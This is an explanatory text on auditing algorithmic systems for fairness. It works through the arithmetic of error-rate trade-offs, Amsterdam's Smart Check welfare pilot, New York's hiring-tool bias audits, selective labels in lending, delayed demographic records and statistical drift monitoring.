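The measures are linked by simple arithmetic. Let p be a group's base rate, here the share of applications that need investigating, and let TPR (the true positive rate) be the model's sensitivity, the share of those that it flags. True positives then make up p × TPR of the whole group, and false positives make up (1 − p) × FPR. Among flagged people, the ratio of false to true positives is FDR ÷ (1 − FDR), so:

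FDR ÷ (1 − FDR) = [(1 − p) × FPR] ÷ [p × TPR]

Rearranging this gives:

FPR = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [FDR ÷ (1 − FDR)] × TPR

For Dutch applicants the right-hand side is 0.89 × 0.66 × 0.44, or about 26%, which matches the table.

Now suppose the city had a model that treated the two groups alike in two respects. It flags half of the applications that need investigating, and a third of its flags are wrong. With base rates of 47% and 60%, the false positive rate has to be 22% for Dutch applicants and 37.5% for the others. The developer cannot remove that gap without making one of the other two quantities unequal. The exceptions are groups with equal base rates and a model that never flags anyone wrongly. (A model that flags nobody who needs investigating also satisfies the equation, but it would be useless.)

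*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses an equivalent equation to explain the dispute over COMPAS, an American tool for predicting reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to be rated high risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied, also correctly, that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be correct for both groups. In data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black and 39% of White defendants reoffended. When reoffending rates differ this much, equally reliable ratings must produce unequal rates of false positives or false negatives, although the equation does not determine how unequal.

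Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without a cut-off. They start from *calibration*: of the people in each group who get a score of 30%, about 30% should turn out to have the property in question. If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, p. Call the average score of people who have the property a, and the average score of everyone else b. Then:

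p = p × a + (1 − p) × b

Fairness seems to require that a and b each be the same in both groups, so that people who behave alike get similar scores. But if p differs between the groups, the same a and b can satisfy the equation for both only when a = 1 and b = 0, which is perfect prediction. The proof does not depend on how the scores were produced, so it applies to caseworkers as much as to algorithms.

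### How much room the proof leaves

The mathematics rules out making all the measures equal between groups, but several gaps can shrink at once. Lighthouse goes too far when it compares the measures to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing bias by one definition always increases it by another.

Smart Check's own figures provide a counterexample. Suppose the city had cancelled a quarter of the flags on non-Dutch applicants at random.

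| Gap between the groups | Original model | After cancelling flags |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 18.5 points | 5.2 points |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 points | 6.3 points |
| False positive share | 4.0 points | 0.4 points |
| False positive rate | 18.0 points | 7.0 points |

Randomly cancelling flags narrows three gaps and widens none. The false discovery rate stays the same because the cancellation removes the same share of correct and incorrect flags. Cancelling flags this way would be a bad policy, since it treats people differently by nationality and misses more of the applications that need investigating. But it shows that most of the original gaps were not mathematically necessary.

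In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) allowed the false positive rate, the false negative rate and the reliability of a flag to differ by up to 5 percentage points between groups. Many combinations of the three stayed within that limit when base rates were less than 20 points apart, and Amsterdam's were 13 points apart. This is compatible with Kleinberg and colleagues' result that near-equality requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction, because a tolerance of 5 points is fairly generous. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites experiments on 18 real datasets that also found the theoretical conflict often overstated in practice.

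Bell and colleagues then searched five real datasets for selections of people that met the conditions. In Taiwanese loan data, where 21% of women and 24% of men were in the group to be identified, they found one for every selection size. They found none for a Ukrainian school test in German, where 27% of rural and 9% of urban students were in that group. Their search used the true outcomes, but a developer has to find a fair selection before the outcomes are known, which is much harder.

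Equal rates can also mislead. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out that a group's false positive rate depends on who is in the group. Suppose another 1,000 non-Dutch people applied for welfare in Amsterdam, all with applications so clearly in order that the model flagged none of them. The non-Dutch false positive rate would drop from 44% to about 13%, but the original applicants would be no better off. A developer can also lower the rate by making predictions worse for one group, in which case chance, rather than risk, determines who is still flagged. Auditors should therefore check the counts behind a rate before treating a change in it as progress.

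### From the first test to cancellation

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely than citizens to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Men were 14% more likely than women to be wrongly flagged.

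Unusually, the city ran the same check on its caseworkers. They were biased too, but in the other direction, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. Overall, the original model showed more bias against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers did.

The city responded by *reweighting* the training data, making some past cases count more than others. It gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one among the cases that had needed investigating, and did the reverse among the cases that had not. This weakened the link the model could learn between signs of a migration background and a faulty application.

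It worked on the city's chosen measure, giving Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share. But the gap in the false discovery rate grew, a trade-off that was not mathematically necessary in this case. The gap between full-time parents, who were already more likely to be wrongly flagged, and other applicants also widened. Lighthouse discovered this widening only because it asked for results by parenthood, which the city had not checked in its bias analysis.

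Before the pilot, the city stated on the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* page that the model treated groups more equally than existing practice did on almost all sensitive characteristics, and that it could spot applications worth investigating better than a member of staff could.

The live pilot ran from June to August 2023, according to Lighthouse, though the city's pages give April as the start. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. Investigations rose instead of falling, and a flagged application was hardly more likely than before to need investigating. In late November 2023 the alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project.

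The city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account. It reports that the model appeared to work better than the old method, that false positives decreased, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. These claims are hard to reconcile with Lighthouse's. If the city flagged more people and the share of correct flags barely changed, it must have wrongly flagged more people. Lighthouse published its data and code, so its version is easier to check. But according to Lighthouse, the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so neither side had a comparison group from the same months.

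### Why the bias may have reversed

The excess of flags is the easiest fault to explain. More than half of the cases in the training data had needed investigating, whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. A model trained on these cases will probably give ordinary applicants scores that are too high, so a cut-off of 0.56 will flag too many of them. Lighthouse thinks the city could have fixed this by raising the cut-off, but finds the reversed bias harder to explain.

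The mismatch in the training data might also explain part of the reversal. The city chose its weights to cancel a pattern among people caseworkers had already selected for investigation. If nationality and errors were less closely linked among ordinary applicants, the same weights would overcorrect and shift the errors onto Dutch applicants. This fits the direction of the change, but nobody has shown that it happened.

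The labels were also unreliable. The city admitted that deciding whether an application was "investigation-worthy" involved subjective interpretation, and small differences in judgement can change the result of an audit. In the table of counts, 354 of every 1,000 non-Dutch applicants were correctly flagged. If staff had wrongly judged 33 of those 354 applications to be investigation-worthy, and had made no such mistakes with Dutch applicants, the false discovery rates would have been equal. Like the caseworkers, the pilot also produced more wrong flags for women and Dutch people. One possible reason is that investigators were less likely to find fault with these groups, which would make any method of selecting them look less accurate.

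Chance is another possible explanation. If the pilot had 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would be 12.2%, or about 98 women compared with 80 men. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. If the model wrongly flagged 20% of the men instead, the same relative gap would arise by chance only about one time in 30. Chance is less convincing as the whole explanation because it would also have to account for the reversal for nationality.

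The pilot was too small to settle the matter. By the standard sample-size formula, reliably detecting a difference between 10% and 12.2% takes about 3,200 people in each group. That is four times the size of the pilot, or roughly a year of applications at the same pace. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing because the city could not rule out that the model was discriminating.

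### What people concluded from it

Groot Wassink ended the project because the city could not be certain of preventing unintended discrimination. No pilot could have met that condition, since even a very large sample leaves some uncertainty, and the caseworkers would not have met it either. A better rule would have set in advance the largest gap the city would accept and the number of applications it needed to check. The stronger reason to stop was that the model had shown no clear benefit to weigh against the risk. It sent more people for investigation without being noticeably better at choosing them.

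Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser who had worked on the project, told the journalists that the city would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again, and that starting with one of the most complicated systems had perhaps been unfortunate. Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, thought that the many technical protocols had obscured political questions that the council had never debated, such as when profiling is justified. Officials told the council about the pilot only in the month it was due to begin. The city estimates that the project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

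Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had called for it to stop before the decision. He argued that the model carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown it to be useful enough to justify that risk. He also warned that equal results for migrants as a whole could hide unfairness to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. Bell and colleagues support this concern mathematically, showing that base rates differ at least as much between such combined groups as between the broader ones, which leaves fewer models that are fair to all of them. Comparisons between these smaller groups are also less certain.

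De Zwart suggested building an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Amnesty International goes further and wants a ban on risk profiling by governments, and it wants public bodies to stop now instead of waiting for the law (van Trigt, 2026, *Amnesty International*).

The people the model would have screened were the first to object. In March 2022, Amsterdam's Participation Council, a 15-member body of welfare recipients and their advocates, advised the city to stop. The council considered it discriminatory to treat characteristics such as year of birth as signs of risk. It also thought that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed age and some other variables but went ahead. The council's main objection was to the profiling itself. That objection would have applied even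 if every group had the same error rates, so none of the four measures could have resolved it.

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, points out that stopping it did not end the discrimination, because the city went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the Participation Council, agrees that the old process discriminates and says the council had always maintained this. She wanted the city to deal with recipients' actual problems, such as benefits that lag behind the cost of living. Amsterdam promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

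## Equity audits with missing, hidden or late data

To compare Smart Check's error rates between groups, Amsterdam needed to know each applicant's nationality and whether the application really needed investigating. Many organisations do not know which groups their applicants belong to, or find out only months later. They also rarely learn whether someone they turned away would have done the job well or repaid the loan. An auditor can partly work around these gaps, but often ends up with a range instead of a single number.

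### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 has led employers to publish many equity audits, most of which lack some group data. The law, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that substantially helps employers choose people for jobs or promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city that it uses the tool.

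*§ 5-300 Definitions* in the Rules of the City of New York defines the *impact ratio*, the main figure in these audits. The auditor divides each group's selection rate (the share of its applicants whom the tool moves forward) by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Auditors calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. For tools that only give scores, they replace the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants.

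People usually judge the ratio by the *four-fifths rule*, from US federal guidelines of 1978. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a group whether or not anyone intended it. The rule is a rough guide, not the legal test for discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, confirms in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that the law requires no action, whatever the result, although other laws prohibit discrimination.

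The federal rule may not last. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces that law in workplaces, plans to repeal its guidelines and projected final action in November 2026, according to the National Law Review. The EEOC (2026) has also proposed ending the workforce reports that supply the race and sex categories for New York's audits. Neither step would repeal the city's law, and auditors can make the same calculation with any threshold. Experts quoted in *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance ‘Gray Area’* (Maurer, 2026) advise employers to keep checking for adverse impact.

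An auditor can calculate the impact ratio without knowing who would have done the job well, which gives it a practical advantage over the error rates in the Amsterdam audit. But this also makes it a weak test of fairness, because a tool that picked the most able men and chose the same share of women at random would score a perfect 1.0.

### What the published audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed every Local Law 144 audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports posted by 31 organisations. The search took hundreds of hours because they knew of no official public list, and some organisations had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address.

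About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit, although an industry report found that more than 98% use software to track applicants. The other companies did not necessarily break the law, because employers decide for themselves whether a tool influences their decisions enough to be covered.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none from comparisons by sex alone.

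These results don't show that half the tools discriminate, because one audit can contain more than 20 ratios, some of them for very small groups. The worked example in *§ 5-301 Bias Audit*, in the Rules of the City of New York, includes a ratio of 0.789 for Native American women, based on an imaginary tool that selected 7 out of 17 of them. One more selection would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Auditors may leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but must still publish its size and selection rate. This avoids meaningless ratios but leaves the smallest groups without a usable comparison.

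### How far unknown applicants can move a ratio

In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several audits it was missing for most. Auditors must report how many applicants this affects, but they leave them out of the ratios.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much difference the missing people could make. If a tool selected s of a group's n known applicants, and x other applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate must lie between two bounds:

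s ÷ (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (n + x)

At both bounds, all the unknown applicants belong to the group. The tool rejected every one of them at the lower bound and selected every one at the upper bound.

Suppose the tool selected 40 of 100 Black applicants, the most selected group's rate is 0.5, and another 50 applicants did not state their race. The published ratio is 0.8, but the bounds are:

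- Lowest: (40 ÷ 150) ÷ 0.5 = 0.53
- Highest: (90 ÷ 150) ÷ 0.5 = 1.2

The published figure is therefore compatible with a severe disadvantage for Black applicants and also with an advantage.

In the audits that disclosed how many people had missing demographic data, 70% of the impact ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case. This overstates the problem because the same unknown applicants can't all belong to every group. When Gerchick and colleagues assumed instead that the unknown applicants divide between groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the share fell to 28%. In the example, if Black applicants made up 20% of those with known race, 10 of the 50 unknown applicants would be Black and the lowest possible ratio would be 0.73.

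Gerchick and colleagues doubt that people with missing data resemble the rest so closely. Even at the lower percentage, many reassuring ratios are uncertain, though neither percentage estimates how many tools discriminate.

The easiest improvement requires no new information, because the employer knows whether the tool selected each of the 50 applicants even though it may not know their race. Suppose the tool selected 22 and rejected 28. The ratio is then lowest if the 28 rejected applicants were Black and the 22 selected were not, which gives (40 ÷ 128) ÷ 0.5 = 0.63. It is highest in the opposite case, which gives (62 ÷ 122) ÷ 0.5 = 1.02.

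This range is less than 60% as wide as the first, but it still includes 0.8. Both calculations hold the most selected group's rate at 0.5, so the true range could be a little wider. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors publish the selection rate of applicants whose group is unknown, though the law does not require them to.

An auditor could also infer people's race from their names and addresses, but DCWP prohibits this in Local Law 144 audits. Asking applicants again is more reliable, though some will still decline.

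Before blaming missing data for an unstable result, an auditor should check how much the result changes when no data is missing. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) used US census survey data to simulate audits that recommend a method for reducing bias. Hiding race and sex labels changed the recommended method in 37% of comparisons, while rerunning the audit with complete labels but different random choices changed it in 54%.

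The reruns also drew different samples of people, which probably raised the second figure. Tomar hid the labels only from the methods being compared and used all of them to measure the gaps between groups, so the study does not show that missing labels do little harm to the measurement itself.

### Pooled and invented applicants

Even an audit with complete group data may reveal little about a particular employer, because auditors can pool records from several employers that use the same tool and from different types of job. An employer may rely on the pooled result if it contributed some data or is using the tool for the first time. A company whose own ratio is 0.6 could publish a ratio of 0.9 if companies with more equal results supplied most of the data. Gerchick and colleagues found identical figures in audits that different companies had posted for HireVue tools, and thought they probably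 came from the same analyses.

Using the median as the cutoff can also hide a gap. Suppose a tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and half of each group scores above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 100, and 70 of them are men, the impact ratio for interviews is 30 ÷ 70, or 0.43.

When there are too few real records, auditors may use "test data" instead, as 16% of the reports did. DCWP set no requirements for such data, to allow flexibility. Some audits used applicant scores from a random number generator, and others used test data that gave every group the same selection rate. Neither kind of data can show how a tool treats real applicants. The city's rules allow this invented data, but they don't allow auditors to estimate the race of real applicants.

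Companies made strong claims despite these weaknesses. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when group data was missing for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

### Weak enforcement

The New York State Comptroller audited DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the findings in December 2025. According to the law firm summary *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (DLA Piper, 2026), the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective". DCWP had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential cases.

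DCWP relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline never reached DCWP. Complaints are also a poor way to detect these violations, because a rejected applicant can't see whether an audit left people out or used invented scores.

DCWP agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day. Another law firm, WilmerHale, expects the department to be more aggressive in its enforcement generally (*Don't Try This in New York City*, 2026). That could produce more audits and fewer violations. But an audit can follow the rules and still leave out half the applicants, so the city would also have to change what it requires auditors to calculate.

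### Outcomes that the decision hides

An employer who rejects an applicant never sees how well that person would have done the job. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, because the true outcome is visible only for people who received a certain decision. In lending, a common example, a bank finds out whether its borrowers repay but not whether the people it rejected would have.

The table shows an invented bank with 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. The bank can see the first four rows but not the last two.

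| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 600 | 300 |
| Approved, and repaid | 540 | 270 |
| Repayment rate among approved applicants | 90% | 90% |
| Rejected | 400 | 700 |
| Rejected, but would have repaid | 100 | 350 |
| Share of all creditworthy applicants who got a loan | 84% | 44% |

More than half of the creditworthy applicants in group B did not get a loan. The bank's managers might still conclude that it treats both groups alike, because its records show the same repayment rate for each.

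Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that equal results among approved applicants do not guarantee equal results among all applicants. Data on approved applicants alone is useless for the measure in the last row, because everyone in that data got a loan and the share is therefore 100% for both groups whatever the bank does. Valdrighi and colleagues also warn that a bank could adjust its system to close the gap it can see while leaving the real one in place.

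The bank can still measure approval rates, which here are 60% and 30%. The resulting impact ratio of 0.5 is a good reason to investigate, but it does not show whether group B's applicants were less likely to repay. *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) makes the same distinction for discrimination cases in court. Once a model is in use, a court can measure gaps in selection rates, but it can't reliably measure accuracy, because repayment is known only for approved loans and can take years.

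The bank can also compare borrowers with the same credit score, as Obermeyer and colleagues compared patients with the same risk score. If group B's borrowers repay more often than group A's at a given score, the score underrates group B. This comparison works only above the cut-off, so the bank would have to assume the same error continues below it.

### Estimating what rejected applicants would have done

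The bank could start by calculating bounds on the share of each group's creditworthy applicants who got a loan, which needs no extra data. If none of group B's 700 rejected applicants would have repaid, the share is 100%. If all of them would have, it is 270 of 970, or 28%. For group A the range is 57% to 100%. The ranges overlap, so we can't tell from them which group the bank treats worse. Bounds are more useful when a system rejects few people. If the bank approved 950 of 1,000 applicants and 90% of them repaid, at least 94% of creditworthy applicants got a loan.

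**Random approvals** give much better evidence. Suppose the bank lends to a random 10% of the people it would normally reject, 40 from group A and 70 from group B. Based on the figures in the table, about 10 of the 40 and 35 of the 70 would repay. The bank would then estimate that its normal policy approves 84% of creditworthy applicants in group A and 44% in group B. The 95% confidence intervals would be roughly 78% to 92% and 38% to 50%. These ranges don't overlap, so the gap is clear.

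About 65 of the 110 loans would go bad. The bank would lose money, and the borrowers who default would be left with debts and a damaged credit record. The bank could limit this harm by making the loans smaller, or by approving more people just below the cut-off and fewer far below it. The second option works only if the bank records each person's chance of approval and allows for it in the analysis.

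In other settings random decisions can have much smaller downsides. An employer can interview a few applicants whom its software ranked low, and the benefits office in the earlier monitoring plan investigates 20 passed applications a month without delaying anyone's payment. Random decisions would be hard to defend where a wrong decision could cause serious injury.

**Outcome prediction** avoids the bad loans. The bank trains a model on approved applicants and uses it to guess which rejected ones would have repaid. The difficulty is that the guesses may be wrong by different amounts for each group. Valdrighi and colleagues show how this distorts a comparison of the share of each group that would repay:

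estimated gap = true gap + (r₁ × e₁ − r₂ × e₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two groups' rejection rates, and e₁ and e₂ are how much the model overestimates the repayment rate among each group's rejected applicants. In the example, 64% of group A and 62% of group B would repay, a true gap of 2 percentage points. Suppose the model predicts that 60% of rejected applicants in each group would have repaid, when the true figures are 25% in group A and 50% in group B. The estimated gap is 2 + (0.4 × 35 − 0.7 × 10) = 9 percentage points.

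The same predictions would also make the bank's lending look fairer than it is. The estimated share of creditworthy applicants who got a loan would be 69% in group A and 39% in group B, a gap of 30 points, when the real gap is 41.

A bank can't calculate its lending model's errors directly, because it never sees whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Valdrighi and colleagues estimate these errors from approved applicants, giving more weight to those who resemble the rejected ones. This requires the bank to have approved at least some similar people. If it has never lent to anyone with a very low income, the method can't estimate how often such people repay. The method did about as well as one given every outcome, but it was tested in partly simulated settings, not on a lender's real customers.

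A small random sample is therefore hard to replace when a system rejects many people. The bank could combine the sample with predictions to get more precise estimates, and use the sample to check those predictions.

### When group data arrives late

Sometimes an organisation obtains the group data too late for its regular checks. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (Gosciak, Koenecke and colleagues, 2025) measured this problem in the records of more than 1,000 US primary care practices. The study examined racial disparities in diagnoses, tests and procedures, not the results of an AI system, but anyone auditing a clinic's risk score by race would depend on the same kind of records.

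The dataset kept a dated copy of every update, so the researchers could reconstruct what an auditor would have seen at any earlier time. It covered 5.3 million adults whose race eventually appeared in the records. Race appeared late for 73% of them, and the delay was at least 60 days for more than half.

Gosciak and colleagues then simulated a check on the first quarter of 2018, covering almost 1.8 million patients. Right after the quarter ended, 41% of them had no recorded race. Three years later, nearly all had one. The researchers kept the health data fixed, so only the race records could change the results.

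Patients with late records were, on average, older and sicker and had more visits, so the first check usually underestimated each group's rates of illness and testing. It understated the share of Hispanic patients who had an HbA1c test, which doctors use to monitor diabetes, by 5.6 percentage points. Errors in the same direction partly cancel when an auditor compares groups. For the HbA1c test, the average error was 4.8 points in a group's rate but 1.3 points in the gap between two groups.

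The errors were more serious in local data. In Arkansas, the first check showed almost no difference in hypertension between Hispanic patients and Asian or Pacific Islander patients, but the complete records showed a gap of more than 5 points. At individual practices, 13% of the estimates were wrong by more than 10 points. The delays might be acceptable in a national report, but a practice that used its own first figures to decide where to act could easily choose the wrong problem.

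The researchers tried to fill in the missing records with a standard method that estimates race from a person's first name, surname and location. A patient with a 70% probability of being Black, for example, counts as 0.7 of a Black patient. The method made the groups' rates more accurate on average, but clearly reduced the errors in the gaps between groups for only three of the six health measures. It identified Hispanic patients well, but was much worse at identifying American Indian and Alaska Native patients.

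Recording race at the first visit would be a better remedy. Delays varied widely between record-keeping systems, and patients whose race was recorded on time were more likely to attend practices whose software automates administrative work. The researchers saw little sign that patients' reluctance to state their race was a major cause. These patterns suggest that better software and registration routines would help, although the study could not establish why the delays happened.

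Until collection improves, an auditor can keep each quarter's cases fixed and repeat the comparison between groups as the records fill in, publishing the share still missing each time. The size of past revisions then shows how far to trust the newest figure. If the first estimate of a gap has typically moved by 2 points, a new estimate of 1 point can't reliably show whether there is a problem. The auditor should also set audit dates in advance, because Gosciak and colleagues warn that a provider could benefit, deliberately or not, from an audit done while the records are incomplete.

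Waiting does not help with people whose group never appears in the data. Gosciak and colleagues excluded about 11% of patients for this reason, so even their final figures may be biased. An auditor would need to calculate bounds for those patients.

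## Detecting change in a running system

Trials and audits describe a system only during the months they covered. Afterwards, the developer may update the model, a hospital may change its laboratory tests, or different people may start to apply. Anyone monitoring the results each week has to decide whether a run of bad results reflects a real decline or chance.

### Changed inputs and a changed link

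Drift can affect a system's inputs, the link between its output and the outcome, or both. For example, if a new university campus opens, many more students will apply and the inputs to the city's benefits tool will change. But if students who score 80 have errors as often as everyone else who scores 80, the tool works as well as before.

Suppose the applicants stay the same but the government simplifies the rules on declaring savings, so many applications that would once have contained an error no longer do. The scores look as they did last year, but far fewer of the flagged applications need investigating. A monitor that checked only the inputs would raise an alarm about the students but would not detect the effect of the rule change.

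*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard terms *covariate shift* for a change in the inputs and *concept drift* for a change in the link between inputs and outcomes. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a harmless case of covariate shift. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health organisation, uses a model to select chronic patients for follow-up by nurses, and found that the values of one blood test used by the model had shifted. The shift could have affected the predictions if the model had relied more heavily on that test.

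The base rate can also change, and this can look like a failing model. The US Veterans Health Administration scores more than 5 million patients for their risk of hospitalisation or death within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) found that the share of high-risk flags that were correct fell from 18.3% to 14.3% between the 2016 and 2020 scores. That meant about 18,000 more false positives, although accuracy and AUC stayed stable. Removing the inputs that had shifted most did not reduce the drift.

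The published rates suggest that the share of correct flags fell mainly because a smaller share of patients were hospitalised or died. The score is a percentile, so a cut-off at the 90th percentile flags a tenth of patients every year, however many are at risk. The share who were hospitalised or died fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, with most of the fall between the 2018 and 2019 scores. If the model had still flagged 48% of these patients, as it did in 2016, the share of correct flags would have dropped to about 14%. Almost all of the decline would therefore have happened even if the model had ranked patients as well as before.

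### Why repeated checks raise false alarms

Suppose the city tests every day whether its error rate has risen, using the usual 5% significance level. Even if nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 independent daily tests is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. Over a year, the city should expect about 18 false alarms.

If the city tests all the data since launch, instead of only the latest day's, the chance of a false alarm grows more slowly because the tests overlap, but it keeps growing for as long as the testing continues. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) makes the same point about ordinary confidence intervals, which are valid only for a sample size chosen in advance.

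Small daily samples can greatly increase false alarms. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring in which the data never changed. One method tested was the population stability index, common in credit scoring, which divides cases into bands and compares the share in each band with a reference. It raised an alarm on all 30 days with 50 cases a day, on about 12 days with 150 cases, and almost never with more than 200. Fifty cases spread over ten bands leave about five in each, so chance alone can change the shares a great deal.

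Singh also tried a stricter threshold to correct for the number of inputs tested, and concludes that it reduced both false alarms and sensitivity. But the detailed results list the same number of false alarms with and without the correction, so the study is better evidence about the index than about the correction.

### The cumulative sum chart

A *cumulative sum chart*, or CUSUM, adds up evidence from week to week instead of testing each week separately. Suppose the tool normally causes two harmful errors a week and the city wants to know quickly if the rate doubles to four. Each week, an analyst calculates:

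S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − k)

Here x(t) is the number of errors this week, S(t−1) is last week's total and k is a fixed allowance. The total starts at zero and can't go negative, so a long run of weeks with few errors doesn't hide a later rise. The city investigates when the total reaches an alarm level, h.

The allowance is the count at which the two rates explain the week equally well. If errors occur independently (a Poisson distribution), a week with x errors is 2ˣ × e⁻² times as likely at a rate of four as at a rate of two. This ratio equals 1 when:

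k = (4 − 2) ÷ ln(4 ÷ 2) = 2 ÷ 0.693 ≈ 2.9

Weeks with three or more errors therefore raise the total, and weeks with two or fewer lower it. In the ten weeks of invented data below, the true error rate doubles after week 5.

| Week | Errors, x | Calculation | Total, S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 + 2 − 2.9 = −0.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 + 3 − 2.9 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.1 + 1 − 2.9 = −1.8 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 + 4 − 2.9 | 1.1 |
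| 5 | 1 | 1.1 + 1 − 2.9 = −0.8 | 0 |
| 6 | 4 | 0 + 4 − 2.9 | 1.1 |
| 7 | 3 | 1.1 + 3 − 2.9 | 1.2 |
| 8 | 5 | 1.2 + 5 − 2.9 | 3.3 |
| 9 | 4 | 3.3 + 4 − 2.9 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 5 | 4.4 + 5 − 2.9 | 6.5 |

With an alarm level of 5, the city would investigate in week 10, even though no single week stands out. A separate 5% test each week would not have raised an alarm, because about one week in 19 would have five or more errors even at the old rate.

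A lower alarm level catches a real change sooner but causes more false alarms. The averages below assume that the total is at zero when the rate doubles, and use k rounded to 3 to allow an exact calculation.

| Alarm level | Average time to a false alarm | Average time to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 85 weeks | 4.2 weeks |
| 5 | 189 weeks | 5.2 weeks |
| 6 | 413 weeks | 6.2 weeks |
| 7 | 895 weeks | 7.2 weeks |

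Each point added to the alarm level roughly doubles the time to a false alarm and delays the detection of a real change by a week. Each week at the doubled rate means two extra harmful errors, so raising the level from 5 to 7 would lead to about four more errors each time the rate doubled, but fewer needless investigations. If a needless investigation happens only once in three or four years and takes someone two days, the lower level is clearly better.

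The chart also detects change faster than a simple limit on the weekly count. Investigating any week with seven or more errors gives a false alarm about every 221 weeks, similar to the chart with an alarm level of 5, but takes nine weeks on average to detect a doubling, compared with five for the chart.

The calculation has to account for how many applications the tool handles. If that number doubles, the expected errors double, and k should too. Errors that arrive in clusters, for example because one faulty letter misleads ten people, will cause more false alarms than the table shows. A chart designed to detect a doubling is also slow to detect a rise from 2 to 2.5, because 2.5 is still below the allowance.

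### Tests that stay valid at every look

A cumulative sum chart will eventually raise a false alarm, so a city that wants to limit the chance of ever raising one needs a different guarantee. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) defines a valid monitor as one whose probability of ever giving a false alarm stays below a chosen limit, α, and makes fast detection the second aim. With such a monitor, the city can check the data as often as it likes and stop at any time without exceeding that limit.

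One such test works like a bet. The city starts with an imaginary £1 and bets each week that the error rate has doubled. Its money changes according to how much better a rate of four explains the week's errors than a rate of two:

M(t) = M(t−1) × 2ˣ⁽ᵗ⁾ × e⁻²

A week with one error multiplies the money by 0.27, and a week with five multiplies it by 4.3. If the true rate is still two errors a week, the expected amount stays at £1. The city raises an alarm when the money reaches £1/α, which is £20 when the limit α is 5%.

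Ville's inequality guarantees that, while the rate is two or lower, the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most 5%. If the chance were higher, a gambler could stop at £20 and end up with more than £1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game.

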